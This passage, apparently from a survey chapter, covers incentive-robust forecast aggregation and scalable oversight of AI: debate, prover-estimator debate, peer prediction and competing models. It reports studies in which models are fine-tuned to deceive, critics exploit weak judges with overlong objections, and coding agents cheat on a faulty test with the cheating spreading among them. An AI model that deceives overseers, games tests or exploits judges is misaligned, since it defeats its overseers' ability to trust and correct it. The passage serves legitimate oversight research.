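Bribes are easier to guard against than existing interests, because the briber has to pay. Suppose ℓ is $10 million, the honest reports of ten experts average 0.5, and a construction company earns 10 cents for every dollar the city spends. The company offers the experts a share of the spending. It must pay that share on the whole $5 million, but it profits only from the increase that the bribe causes. With quadratic payments, a budget of $100,000 is enough to make every such bribe unprofitable. Wüthrich and colleagues prove a more general version.

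Experts can also gain by colluding when they have no outside stake. Suppose two experts are each scored by squared error and believe 0.4 and 0.8. If they report honestly, their errors add up to 0.40 if the event happens and 0.80 if it doesn't. If both report 0.6 instead, the totals are 0.32 and 0.72. Their total error falls by 0.08 either way, and their reports no longer show that they disagreed. Neyman credits Chun and Shachter with showing that separate proper scoring rules allow this kind of collusion, and constructs a joint payment rule that prevents it. Whether any rule can prevent broader kinds of collusion is an open question.

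None of this helps if a forecaster can change the outcome. For example, an employee who has predicted a late software release could delay it. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) studies traders who hold a contract on whether an asset's price will end above some level, then trade the asset to push its price across that level. This is most profitable when the price is close enough to the level for their trades to determine whether the contract pays out.

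### Traders with interests outside the market

In a prediction market, a trader with an outside interest can mislead the other traders as well as whoever reads the price. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, gives the example of a vaccine maker that wants a health agency to expect a bad flu season. In the paper's model, Alice and then Bob each trade once under the logarithmic rule. Alice also receives an outside payoff that rises with the final price, and Bob knows this.

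Suppose there are two independent 80% tests, the prior is 1/2, b = 100, and Alice gains $3 for every percentage point on the final price. If Bob took her trade at face value, she would bluff after a negative result. Moving the price to 0.8 instead of 0.2 would cost her $83 in expected market profit but raise Bob's final price by 44 points, which is worth $132 to her.

Alice can still convince Bob that her result is positive by overshooting, for example by moving the price to 0.895. If her result were negative, moving the price that high would cost her as much as she could gain by it, so Bob can take 0.895 as proof of a positive result and set the price at the pooled forecast. The overshoot costs Alice about $4 in expected profit. Chen and colleagues compare this to Spence's job-market model, in which able workers acquire costly education to distinguish themselves.

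This works only if Alice is willing to push the price at least as high after a positive result as after a negative one, which isn't true for every information structure. Even when it is, the game has other equilibria in which her trade doesn't fully reveal her result. In one, Alice moves the price to 0.8 after every positive result and after about 42% of negative ones, and Bob discounts her trade accordingly. Chen and colleagues give reasons to expect the informative equilibrium, but they don't rule out the others. If Bob is unsure whether Alice has an outside interest, and that interest would be large enough, no equilibrium reveals all the information, because she can pretend to have no such interest.

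The evidence from actual markets is mixed. Chen and colleagues describe a laboratory market in which half the traders earned a bonus for higher prices. The rest traded against them, and the prices stayed accurate. Before the 1999 Berlin state election, a party emailed its members asking them to buy its contracts, which moved the price temporarily. Rasooly and Rozzi made random trades on Manifold, and the effects lasted at least 60 days.

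The outside interest may be a second market. *Composition of Markets with Conflicting Incentives* (Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Moller, 2010) illustrates a model by Dimitrov and Sami with an example of two markets, each on a different question. Alice knows the answer to the first question, which is yes-or-no. Her answer also rules out two of the four possible outcomes of the second question, and Bob has evidence that would settle which of the remaining two is right. Bob trades before Alice in the second market. If she reveals her answer in the first market, Bob can move the second to the correct outcome and leave her no profit there. If she keeps quiet, she earns $69.30 in the second market when its b is 100. She therefore does better to stay silent in the first market if that market's b is below 100, even though both markets use a proper scoring rule.

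### Accurate until it matters

If a party distorts its reports in the same way every time, others can detect the distortion from past outcomes. If the event happens half the time when Alice reports 0.6, Bob can learn to read her 0.6 as 0.5 without knowing k. Shi and colleagues corrected the language models' reports in much the same way. The method works only if the distortion is stable and different beliefs produce different reports.

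A record offers no protection against a party that is accurate until the case that matters. Suppose Bob reports honestly 1,000 times and then lies once, when he has a lot to gain. Before the lie, his record is the same as that of someone who will never lie, so no analysis of it can tell them apart. Even afterwards, the lie barely changes his record, adding at most 1 to his total squared error and less than 0.001 to his average. Calibration and the guarantees for online weighting also concern totals or averages, so they can hold even if the one false report decides something a thousand times more important than all the others.

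Reputation deters Bob only if his future reports are worth more to him than the lie, which they won't be if he plans to stop reporting soon. The combiner can limit how far any single report moves the forecast, but this also wastes good evidence. It is better if Bob can't tell which cases matter, because he would then have to lie in ordinary cases too, and those lies would appear in his record.

A party can also mislead people with perfectly calibrated forecasts. Neyman describes an example by Kamenica and Gentzkow in which a judge must decide 100 cases and knows that 30 of the defendants are guilty. The prosecutor knows which ones, and wants as many convictions as possible. She groups the 30 guilty defendants with 29 innocent ones and tells the judge, truthfully, that 30 of these 59 are guilty. Each then has a 51% chance of being guilty, so the judge convicts all 59. The prosecutor's forecasts,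 51% for these defendants and 0% for the other 41, would pass any test of calibration. Yet the judge decides only 71 cases correctly, one more than by acquitting everyone. With the prosecutor's information, the judge would have decided all 100 correctly.

### What an honest party keeps in an agreement protocol

If Alice follows the protocol of Collina and colleagues and Bob doesn't, her algorithm can still keep her swap regret low after each of Bob's forecasts, whatever he sends, because the theory already covers cases chosen by an adversary.

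In the long run, even if Bob lies, her forecasts will not be much less accurate than those of the best model in her own class. They also won't be much worse than the forecasts Bob has just sent, because copying him is one of the alternatives she competes with. If he always reports the reverse of what he believes, she learns to reverse his reports.

Alice loses the guarantees that depend on both parties. Bob can prevent agreement, or withhold all his evidence by repeating one number, and she is then no longer guaranteed to match the best joint model. If Bob speaks last, the final forecast may be bad, so Alice should act on her own last forecast instead. Her guarantees also apply only to totals over many days, so after 1,000 honest days Bob can still mislead her badly on the next.

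### When nobody learns the outcome

For some questions, a combiner never has an answer it can use to score reports. A teacher may not have time to check the grades that students give each other's essays, and a forecast for the year 2100 can't be scored in time to reward the forecaster. *Peer prediction* instead rewards people for reports that help predict someone else's report.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies a version of this method to language models. An expert gives a probability for Bob's answer before and after seeing Alice's, and Alice's score is the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a test that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors and a prior of 1/2. If Alice's result is positive, Bob's is also positive with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An honest "positive"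 from Alice raises the expert's probability that Bob will say "positive" from 0.5 to 0.68. When Bob is honest, Alice's expected score is 0.096 bits for an honest report and −0.296 bits for a lie.

That assumption matters, as the payments show when Alice and Bob coordinate:

| What Alice and Bob both do | Payment if the expert expects honesty | Payment if the expert has learned how their answers are related |
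|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| Report the opposite of their results | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| Always say "positive" | 0.444 | 0 |
| Say "positive" if the patient's birthday is an even date | 0.444 | 1 |

An expert who naively expects honest answers pays the most for useless ones. Qiu and colleagues also pay the expert for accurate probabilities, so the expert has a reason to learn how the participants behave. They prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, and that no one earns more in any other equilibrium. Always saying "positive" is still an equilibrium, because if Bob does it, nothing Alice says can help predict his answer. The theorem assumes that each party's only private information is their own answer, so it doesn't cover the birthday code. An expert who has learned that Alice's and Bob's answers always match, but doesn't know the code, pays each of them 1 bit, more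 than ten times what they would earn by being honest.

*Bayesian truth serum*, which Prelec introduced in 2004, uses the same two questions as the surprisingly popular method, but respondents earn money based on their replies. They earn more for accurately predicting how others will answer, and for giving answers that are more common than people predicted.

In a large crowd with independent 80% tests, someone with a positive result expects 68% of the others to have one too. She expects their average prediction of that share to be 56%, because those with negative results will predict 32%. So she expects "positive" to be more common than predicted and "negative" to be less common, and she answers honestly. But if everyone answers "positive" and predicts that everyone else will, their predictions are perfect and the organizer learns nothing about their test results.

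Outside stakes are also a problem, and Wüthrich and colleagues knew of no peer prediction method that handles them. In the example with two tests, Alice scores 0.39 bits more by being honest than by lying. If the organizer pays $100 a bit, anyone who offers her more than $39 can buy a false report.

Despite these weaknesses, peer prediction did well in tests on language models. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to be deceptive. Training it on peer prediction scores then restored most of its lost truthfulness, even when the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Using a small model to judge answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when they were more than 100 times larger. A weak expert can be enough because peer prediction scores answers by how much they help the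 expert predict the other answers, which doesn't require the expert to identify the right one.

These tests don't show that the method would still work if models coordinated. Kim and colleagues also found that models often make the same mistakes. This may help models predict each other well, and peer prediction would reward this agreement.

Qiu and colleagues' second theorem allows participants to have different priors, but it requires a large and varied group. With four possible answers, moderate differences in beliefs, and tolerances of 0.1, about 1,300 participants and 1,300 experts are enough. Someone might still gain up to 0.1 by lying (0.14 bits, if the logarithms are natural), which is more than the whole payment for honest reporting in the example.

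*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) extends the idea to markets by scoring traders against the forecast of a reference agent. The more additional evidence the agent has, the less a trader can gain by misreporting.

### Dishonest experts in a crowd

Guo and Kong (2025) study the *truncated mean* in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*. It can be used when a combiner can't pay experts and has no track record for them, but knows that at most k of the n experts are dishonest. The rule discards the k highest and k lowest reports and averages the rest. In the paper's main model, each expert reports "high" or "low". If one of ten experts is dishonest and seven report "high", the rule discards one "high" and one "low" and returns 6/8, or 0.75.

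In Guo and Kong's model, the honest experts are equally accurate, but their errors may be correlated in ways the combiner doesn't know. The dishonest experts know the outcome, see every other report and can coordinate. Guo and Kong measure the combiner's regret against someone who sees only the honest reports and knows how they are related. They prove that if the dishonest share is small enough, the truncated mean has the lowest possible regret under absolute loss, which is the distance between the forecast and the outcome.

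For experts who are right 80% of the time and a prior of 1/2, "small enough" means at most 37.5%:

| Share of dishonest experts | Regret of the plain average | Regret of the truncated mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 30% | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 37.5% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When 37.5% of the experts are dishonest, the rule is no better than ignoring everyone. The rule can withstand a smaller share if the experts are less accurate. Regret depends on the share of dishonest experts, not their number, so a larger crowd doesn't help by itself.

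In a worst case with ten experts, one dishonest expert can keep the combiner from being certain of the outcome. When the event happens, either all nine honest experts or just one of them say "high". When it doesn't, either eight or none do. Someone who saw only the honest reports would always know the outcome. But the dishonest expert can say "high" when the event won't happen and "low" when it will, so the combiner sees either nine or one "high" reports in both cases. When it sees nine, the event happens only 77.5% of the time.

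The combiner also needs to know roughly how many experts are dishonest, because regret grows with the error in its estimate of k. Under squared error, it must also know the prior and the experts' accuracy, or it can do no better than answering 1/2. If it knows them, the best rule is a more cautious version of the truncated mean. With one dishonest expert in ten, that rule's forecast stays between 0.225 and 0.775, even if all ten experts say "high".

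This can be too cautious in practice. Guo and Kong trained 100 image classifiers on different samples of one dataset and added dishonest ones. When the dishonest classifiers always opposed the honest majority, the squared-error rule did best, with majority vote close behind. When a few dishonest classifiers answered at random, a plain average did better than the squared-error rule.

The positive results don't carry over to experts who report probabilities. Suppose the outcome is 1, and one honest expert knows this and reports 1, while the other honest experts know nothing and report 1/2. If a single dishonest expert reports 0, the combiner receives one 1, one 0 and many 1/2s. It would receive the same reports if the outcome were 0 and the dishonest expert reported 1. It can therefore do no better than predict 1/2, while someone who could identify the honest experts would make no error. The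 regret is 1/4, however many honest experts there are.

More generally, Guo and Kong show that the damage depends on how much k experts could change the pooled forecast by changing their reports. This is a serious limitation when experts hold different evidence, because an expert who knows something nobody else knows can change the pooled forecast a great deal. Their report will also often look like an outlier, and trimming protects the combiner from liars partly by discarding such reports.

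### One informed party and nothing to check

The combiner is in the weakest position when only one party has evidence, that party has a stake in the forecast, and there is no payment, record or second opinion. Economists call such communication *cheap talk*. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model.

Suppose only Alice knows the probability p of an event, and Bob initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Bob wants his forecast to equal p, while Alice wants it to be p + d. Each loses the squared distance between the forecast and their own target. With d = 0.1, Bob can't correct Alice's report by subtracting 0.1, although he could when a scoring rule tied her payment to her report. Here her report affects her loss only through Bob's forecast, so if she expected him to subtract 0.1, she would report p + 0.2.

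Alice can still communicate something by naming a range. Suppose she says only whether p is below or above 0.3. Bob then forecasts the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. If p is exactly 0.3, Alice's target is 0.4, which is equally far from both forecasts, so she is indifferent between them. She prefers 0.15 for any lower p and 0.65 for any higher p, so she has no reason to lie about the range.

With more ranges, the same indifference must hold at every boundary. If the boundaries are a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, Alice's target at aᵢ must be halfway between the middles of the two neighboring ranges:

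aᵢ + d = (aᵢ₋₁ + 2aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁)/4.

This rearranges to

aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + 4d,

so each range is 4d wider than the one below it. N ranges fit between 0 and 1 only if 2N(N − 1)d is less than 1.

| Alice's bias d | Most ranges possible | Bob's mean squared distance from p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 |

In the last row, Bob learns nothing. He may also learn nothing when d is small, because there is always an equilibrium in which he ignores Alice, so she has no reason to say anything informative. If she just wants his forecast to be as high as possible, every equilibrium is like this, because she would always send whichever message raised his forecast most.

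In cheap talk, Alice can say anything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with models in which parties can withhold evidence but not lie about it. Suppose Alice can either prove what p is or stay silent, and she wants Bob's forecast to be as high as possible. If Bob forecasts the average p when she is silent, she will prove every p above average. Silence then means p is below average, so Bob lowers that forecast, and she gains by proving any p above the new one. This continues until she stays silent only when p has its lowest possible value, so Bob learns p in every case.

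## Can an overseer pool information from AI systems more capable than itself?

Someone who oversees an AI system more capable than herself can face several of these problems at once. The system may know things she doesn't and may gain by misleading her, and she may never learn the outcome. Researchers call the task of supervising such systems *scalable oversight*. If she has only one system and can't check anything it says, she is in much the same position as the listener in cheap talk, who learns nothing when the speaker's bias is large. But she can often check a small part of an argument even when she can't check the whole. She can also consult several systems and reward them for exposing each other's mistakes.

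### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Only one system can win, so each has a reason to point out the other's errors. The hope is that lying will be harder than refuting a lie.

The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument. Suppose one system reports the result of a calculation with a million steps, and the other says the result is wrong. The first states the intermediate result at the halfway point, and the second says which half contains the mistake. After 20 such divisions, only one step is left, and the judge can check it by hand.

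*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One system writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. They narrow their disagreement to which version of a library is installed, which a person can look up without understanding the rest of the code. The 2018 paper proved that debates of this kind let a judge with limited computing power settle problems far too hard for it to solve alone. But the proof assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power.

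### Flaws that nobody can find

Debaters with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes, and a dishonest debater claims that x is prime. Both debaters can learn from a fast test that x has a factor, but there is no known fast way to find it. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors, from 2 up to the square root of x, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor.

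Exactly one of these ten claims is false. Under the rules, the honest debater can win only by finding it, and she has to guess. If she guesses correctly, her opponent divides that claim's range into ten smaller ones, and she has to guess again. The dishonest debater therefore nearly always wins. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Barnes described in 2020 after such arguments arose in experiments.

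Prover–estimator debate gives the second debater an easier job. One system, the *prover*, defends a claim by splitting it into subclaims, and the other, the *estimator*, only has to give probabilities:

1. The estimator gives a probability that the main claim is true.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a joint distribution for which subclaims are true. If this implies a different probability for the main claim, the prover gains if it named the right direction in step 2 and loses if it named the wrong one.
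4. The prover picks a subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it, with larger rewards each round. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the estimator's distribution.

In the example, the estimator assigns a probability of zero to the claim that x is prime. It then treats exactly one of the ten ranges as containing a factor, with each range equally likely. Each subclaim, that a particular range contains no factor, therefore has a probability of 90%, but the chance that all ten are true is still zero, so the estimates are consistent. The prover can pick a range and object that 90% is too low, and it will probably be right, but the error is only 10 percentage points. If it hides the flaw again among ten smaller ranges, the error falls to 1 point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw that neither it nor the estimator can find.

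### What the guarantee assumes

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's expected payoff low unless the prover usually answers correctly. This estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but only by a limited factor if each claim has few subclaims. Each extra subclaim per round multiplies the bound on the estimator's computation by more than eight.

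An honest prover can also win, provided it knows the answer to every subclaim it might have to defend and its argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. Suppose a drug's approval depends on whether most studies support it, and two-thirds do. Reversing a random quarter of the favorable studies would be just enough to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If an argument needs all of ten subclaims to be true, reversing one at random overturns it, even though each subclaim had only a 10% chance of being reversed, so ρ is 10.

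Stability affects the method's usefulness more than its safety. The estimator can still defeat unstable false arguments, but it will also defeat unstable true ones, because the protocol can't distinguish between them. A correct mathematical proof with many essential steps might fail for this reason.

The guaranteed reward for honesty can also be very small. An honest prover expects at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the argument. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is 1/4,096, while the reward in the last round alone can be as large as 1. This could be a faint signal to train on. The theorem also treats the final human judgment as correct. (The July 2026 version of the paper fixes an error in the original theorem, which came from the way it defined stability.)

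### Hidden evidence and better reasoning

Experiments on debate have tested two different advantages that debaters can have over a judge. In some, the debaters can read a text that the judge can't, so they have to pass on evidence. In others, the judge has the same material but is worse at working out what it implies, so debate can help only by making the evidence easier to use.

Earlier studies described in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggest that debate helps judges more when they can't see information that the debaters can. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges answer questions about a passage they couldn't read, but the advantage weakened when judges could see the passage. Another 2024 study, led by Kenton, gave weak judges the full problem and found small gains or none.

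Many of these experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Researchers usually assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 result in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and so became less accurate.

Elasky and colleagues tested the case where no information is hidden. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the debate version, a second copy of the strong model could agree or disagree with the solution. In the comparison version, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions.

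| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain from adding a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairings with no gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had a critic's opinion to summarize. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a stronger model helps a judge only if it is stronger at the judge's own task.

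Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Most of the benefit came from one independent critique, so a procedure with only an answer, a critique and a verdict would have done about as well.

### Human judges

Debate may help human judges in cases where it doesn't help AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar technologies, such as mirror life. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite claims, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

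Human accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. People who heard from a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. The gain from debate is encouraging, but guessing at random would score 50%, so about half of the improvement could have come from judges simply losing confidence in a mistaken belief. The single-adviser group started above 50%, so it could not have improved in this way. Accuracy on related claims that the debaters hadn't discussed rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could also be chance.

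Weighted voting among several people raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop was not statistically significant. None of the methods tested for combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy.

Very weak judges may do better if the advisers cooperate instead of debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers work through their disagreement step by step, and the judge then assesses what they have agreed on. With one pair of advisers, this method beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but trailed it by about 3 points for stronger ones. The method also makes the judge more dependent on the advisers' agreement, which could be a false consensus, since two advisers with the same bias might have no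 disagreement to resolve.

### Training against a judge

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of debates doesn't show what will happen once a system learns from the judge's verdicts. A model rewarded for convincing a judge can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is a form of *reward hacking*. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this by training a model on mathematics problems with a weaker judge (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself, and the training never used the correct answers.

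When the judge saw only the model's solutions, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. In the debate version, a copy of the model criticized each solution and received more reward when the judge rejected that solution. Peak accuracy with the critic was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The gain was small, but accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. This helps a developer who doesn't know the correct answers and so can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

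The critic could exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer, and it won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though they may also have ruled out some useful explanations. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to such exploitation unless developers restrict the debaters. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which critics learned to win with spurious objections.

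### Judges who can be persuaded

People also respond to the sheer quantity of argument. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change participants' views on British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had time to prepare and earned bonuses for success. AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than these debaters.

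The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. These limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation.

The number of claims an adviser made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also largely unable to tell when an adviser was wrong. The share of false claims correlated only 0.05 with their sense that the adviser had lied or made things up. Most of the effect on opinions faded within five to ten months, but that is little help to an overseer who has to act on her judgment immediately.

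These conversations had one persuader and no opponent, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. An equally persuasive opponent might cancel out the persuader, but that would only leave the judge where she started. Debate works only if the truth gives one side an advantage, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. When Carro and colleagues had panels of similar AI judges deliberate, judges in a correct minority gave up their answers more often than judges in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. In more diverse panels, the pattern reversed. Both the Google DeepMind experiment and the persuasion experiments suggest limiting how much each side can say, so that the judge has time to check it.

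### Competition between misaligned models

Debaters want to win, but AI systems might instead want to influence what the user does. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study a user who consults several AI models, each with a different goal. Let u(a, y) be the value to the user of taking action a when the state of the world is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be its value to model i. The main assumption is that some set of non-negative weights wᵢ, which sum to 1, and some constant c satisfy

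|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. No single model has to share the user's goal, and the user doesn't need to know the weights.

Suppose a doctor consults models from several drug companies. Each model's goal includes the patient's welfare, but also its own company's gain if the doctor prescribes that company's drug. If the doctor must prescribe one of these drugs, exactly one company gains, whichever she chooses. The average of the models' goals is therefore the doctor's goal plus a constant, and ε is zero.

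Collina and colleagues assume that the models first commit to how they will converse, and that the user then makes the best use of them. If a perfectly aligned model could teach her which action is best, then in every equilibrium she does at most 2ε worse than she would with that model. To prove this, they suppose that one model switches to the conversation an aligned model would have. In equilibrium, no model would gain by switching. Averaging the models' gains with the weights above shows that the user would gain at most 2ε from the switch.

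A second theorem covers a less strategic user who states her honest expectations in each round and then chooses better actions with higher probability. She also does nearly as well as possible if her evidence and the models' are rectangle substitutes, the condition that makes agreement imply accuracy. But with two actions and a 10% chance of failing to agree, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.1 in her beliefs only after about 60 trillion rounds. In a third version, the user tests all the models in advance and then uses only the best one. She again loses at most 2ε compared with a perfectly aligned model, without any assumption about how their evidence is related.

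### When every model has the same bias

The drug example works because the companies' interests conflict. Suppose instead that every model gains 0.2 whenever the doctor prescribes any drug. One drug improves the health of half the patients by 0.3 and worsens the health of the other half by 0.1, and only the models can tell which patients it would help.

If every model recommends the drug for everyone, the doctor will prescribe it, because the average benefit is 0.1. With honest advice, she would treat only the patients it helps, for an average benefit of 0.15. But no model gains by identifying the patients the drug harms, because each prescription adds 0.2 to the model's payoff and the harm subtracts only 0.1. Recommending the drug for everyone is therefore an equilibrium, and adding a hundred more models with the same bias wouldn't change it. This is consistent with the theorem, because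 the smallest possible ε is 0.1, which allows a loss of up to 0.2, and the doctor loses 0.05.

One model with the opposite bias is enough to fix this. Suppose an insurer's model gains 0.2 when the doctor does not prescribe. Giving equal weight to this model and one of the others cancels the two biases, so ε is zero. The insurer's model does best by identifying the patients whom the drug would harm. Lying about the rest would gain it 0.2 but lose it the 0.3 it gets from their benefit. The doctor therefore needs models whose biases conflict, not just more models.

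Collina and colleagues also show that the assumption would hold if developers all aimed at the user's goal and missed it in independent, unbiased ways. With ten actions and ten states, 415 such models would be enough to bring ε below 0.1 with 95% probability. But language models tend to make the same mistakes, and developers who train on similar data and feedback may all miss the user's goal in the same direction.

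The experiments provide some evidence of this. Collina and colleagues used 100 versions of a prompt to produce 100 sets of movie ratings, and treated average human ratings as the user's goal. The best weighted average had 71% lower squared error than the best single version, but the plain average did worse than that version. If the errors had been independent and unbiased, averaging 100 of them would have removed nearly all the error. In a similar test on ethical judgments, the best weighted average reduced the error by 52%, but a language model stood in for the user.

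These results suggest that a mixture of models can match a user better than any one model does. They don't show that ε is small, because they measure average error, while the theorem needs a limit on the error for each relevant action and state. Collina and colleagues also simulated a simplified version of the game with up to six models, in which the user always did at least as well as the theory guarantees, and often better. They call their analysis highly stylized, since it assumes that the models reach an equilibrium and that the user can correctly interpret everything she learns.

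### Peer prediction across capability gaps

Competition needs models with conflicting goals, while peer prediction needs models whose honest answers help predict each other. In Qiu and colleagues' tests on language models, peer prediction got better at identifying deceptive answers as the models being scored got larger relative to the model scoring them.

The study compared copies of the same model instructed to answer either honestly or deceptively, so the copies differed in honesty but not ability. The models being scored had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the scoring models had between 0.135 and 7 billion. Adding more models of either kind made the scores better at predicting honesty. In the training experiment, scores from a model with 0.135 billion parameters restored more truthfulness than direct judgments from one with 7 billion.

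This is the most encouraging result on large capability gaps, but the deception was simple. Three of the four models that produced the training answers had no instruction to deceive, so the scorer could predict honest answers from each other most easily. The deceptive models were following a prompt and had no plan to defeat the scoring method. The scores also only rank answers against each other, so they can't show whether the best answer is good enough.

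### Overseers that resemble the systems they oversee

Critics, competing models and peer prediction all work less well if the systems make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) applies this concern to AI overseers. A judge's accuracy alone doesn't show how many of a model's mistakes it will catch. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong, and a judge, which would get 20 wrong itself, rejects any answer that differs from its own. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, it will reject about 8 of the 10 wrong answers. If it makes all of the model's mistakes and 10 more of its own, it will accept all 10 wrong answers and reject 10 right ones.

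Using several similar judges doesn't solve the problem. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three AI judges was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that the best single judge outperformed the whole panel.

Systems that start out independent can also become alike by seeing each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test. Correct code failed the test, and agents could pass only by cheating in a way the instructions forbade. In 17 experiments with a total of about 20,000 agents running on six commercial models, Vaid varied what agents could see of other agents' work.

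When agents running on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record, 94% cheated after seeing a cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the code of six neighbors, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. An overseer who treated these agents as independent sources would greatly overestimate the evidence their agreement provided.

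In one experiment, cheating spread among AI agents even though an AI reviewer caught almost all of it. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the shared record still cheated. One explanation is that even a rejected cheat shows other agents a way to pass the test. An overseer could therefore keep rejected work out of the record, or collect each agent's answer before it sees the others'. But separating the agents also keeps them from sharing useful evidence, which agreement protocols depend on.

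Warnings from honest agents worked better. Three rounds after the first cheat began to spread in the networks, 30% of agents were cheating, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. In a smaller experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings. Warnings were much less effective once the cheat had been marked as accepted in the record.

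How far the cheat spread also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied it, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.
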